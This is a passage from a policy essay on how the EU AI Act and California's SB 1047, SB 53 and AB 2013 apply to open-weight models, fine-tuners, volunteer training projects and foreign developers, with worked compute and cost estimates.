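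Developers also cannot charge for a model if they want to keep the EU's open-source exemption. A developer that gives a model away to hobbyists but sells licences to businesses loses the exemption, and one that collects users' personal data in return for access may lose it too, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. In their letter on SB 1047, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked lawmakers for a broad definition of open source because developers often add restrictions to prevent misuse of their models. Under the EU's narrower definition, a developer may have to choose between such restrictions and the exemption.

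A model with systemic risk loses the open-source exemption, however free its licence is. *Recital 104*, in the act's preamble, states that openness alone is not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the rules. Its developer must therefore meet all the extra duties, including protecting the weights from theft. That protection makes sense before release but has little purpose once anyone can download the weights.

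Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives about 9 × 10^24 operations, which would cost roughly $18 million at $3 per chip-hour. This amount of computation is less than a tenth of the American threshold and about 12 percent below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With a suitable licence, the company would have to provide only a copyright policy and a data summary under the EU rules.

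The company is only just below the EU threshold, however. It would cross it by training on 34 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion, and any reinforcement learning or private synthetic data would add to the compute count. With the permitted error of 30 percent, the true figure could be as high as 1.15 × 10^25. The company may not have to keep technical documentation, but it would need good compute records to show that it qualified for the exemption.

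### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider under EU rules if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 49-billion-parameter model, that threshold is about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $6 million at $3 per chip-hour. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

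The EU limit for people who modify a model is a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 3.3 × 10^25, almost the same as SB 1047's limit for fine-tuning. But the EU limit is lower for smaller models, so people who modify them can reach it with much less compute. Those who do need to document only their own changes and new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, a modifier above the limit must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

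If someone modifying a model does not know how much compute was used to train the original and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. The limit is a third of 10^23 operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

Even a $50,000 fine-tune can exceed the fixed limit, which applies when the fine-tuner cannot estimate the original model's compute. Such a fine-tune takes about 2.4 × 10^22 operations if chips rent for $3 an hour and 3.6 × 10^22 if they rent for $2. Both figures are around 1 percent of the normal limit for the 49-billion-parameter model, but the second exceeds the fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^22. A developer that publishes its model's size and number of training tokens therefore greatly reduces uncertainty for people who build on it.

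### A data summary at any size

AB 2013, California's training-data law, has no minimum for compute, cost or revenue. It covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, even if the system is free. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes the system's functions or performance.

Suppose two programmers spend $50,000 fine-tuning an open model to answer questions about tenants' rights, and put it on a free website. Their spending is only 0.5% of the $10 million limit for fine-tuning in SB 1047, and they are far from being frontier developers under SB 53. But if Californians can use the website, they probably have to publish a summary covering the same twelve topics as xAI's. The duty concerns data that the developer itself used, so on a natural reading they would describe their own legal questions and answers, not the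 trillions of tokens used to train the original model.

A small open-source project that kept notes on where it found its training data might write the summary in an afternoon. The work could take weeks if the project combined a dozen data sets from the internet without recording their owners or licences. The maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation is 5 percent of a $50,000 budget, so the law gives a project of that size a stronger reason to comply than it gives the companies whose data interest the public most.

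There is a good argument for covering small developers, since a cheap model can contain stolen artwork or private medical records just as an expensive one can. But small developers do not need the same disclosure form as large ones. California could let a fine-tuner link to the original developer's summary and add a short note about new data. The EU already makes a similar concession to smaller companies by letting them list fewer web domains.

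### Shared, unfinished and foreign models

Some groups train a model on computers that belong to many people. If each volunteer's graphics card does 2 × 10^13 useful operations a second, about 160 cards running for a year could reach the EU's threshold of 10^23 operations, and about 160,000 could reach the US threshold of 10^26 for frontier developers. Slow home internet connections would increase the number of cards needed. A large volunteer project could therefore come under European rules but is very unlikely to become a frontier developer in the United States.

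No volunteer would have used more than a tiny part of the compute, so it matters whether the law applies to the group or to each member. SB 1047 defined a "person" to include a group acting in concert, and Calvin expected courts to stop people from splitting up fine-tuning to evade the limit. According to Freshfields, the coordinator of a joint project in the EU is usually the provider, although the group itself may be the provider instead. Treating the coordinator as the provider is practical because it knows the model's size and the number of tokens, and can calculate the compute from them without collecting logs from every volunteer. The coordinator should also record where contributed data came from.

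A company might also stop training early and let someone else finish. For example, one company could use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and publish the weights, and an unrelated company could then train it further with 4 × 10^25. At $3 per chip-hour, the second company would record $83 million in computing costs for a model that took $250 million of computing. Neither company has used 10^26 operations, so the finished model appears to fall outside SB 53.

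A model that one company trained and another finished might have escaped SB 1047 as well, because the bill's limit for fine-tuning applied only to models that were already covered. If the two companies were affiliates that had split the work to avoid liability, a court could have treated them as one when imposing penalties. In the EU, the base model would already be above the systemic-risk threshold, and the second company would become a provider by adding half as much compute again. If the first company finished the model itself or paid someone to do so, the later work would count as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). American lawmakers could close the gap by counting the compute behind the original weights when they classify the finished model.

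With foreign developers, enforcing the rules is a bigger problem than defining whom they cover. Wiener said SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill did not mention a connection to the state. A foreign laboratory that sells access to Californians is clearly doing business there, but one that only posts free weights on an international website has a better argument that it is not. AB 2013 is clearer because it depends on whether Californians can use the system.

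Even if the law applies, California may have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States. The state could more easily take action against the site hosting the model, but hosts generally have no duty under these laws to check a developer's documents. The EU has a similar difficulty with foreign open-source developers whose models fall below the systemic-risk threshold, because they are exempt from appointing a European representative. Their models may still be easier to check than their paperwork, because officials can download the weights and test them without permission.

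### Whether openness brings better records

Open weights let outsiders repeat a developer's tests, but they don't reveal where the training data came from or how the company spent its money. The evidence on whether open developers document these things better is mixed. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored below average in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the top scorer, IBM, also publishes the weights of its Granite models. DeepSeek has also published more about how it trained its models than most closed developers. The index covers too few companies to show whether releasing weights affects how much else a developer discloses.

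There is also little evidence that documentation rules have stopped open releases. Andreessen Horowitz's letter gives two examples of companies withholding AI products from the EU because of its regulations. Apple's delays concerned a competition law for large technology companies. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold from the EU an open-weight version of Llama that could handle images as well as text, but this was more than a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. GovAI, whose study included Meta's releases, attributed most regulatory delays in Europe to data protection law.

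No company is publicly known to have withheld an open-weight model because of SB 53 or AB 2013. Such a decision would be easy to miss, since a company that keeps its weights private does not have to explain why.
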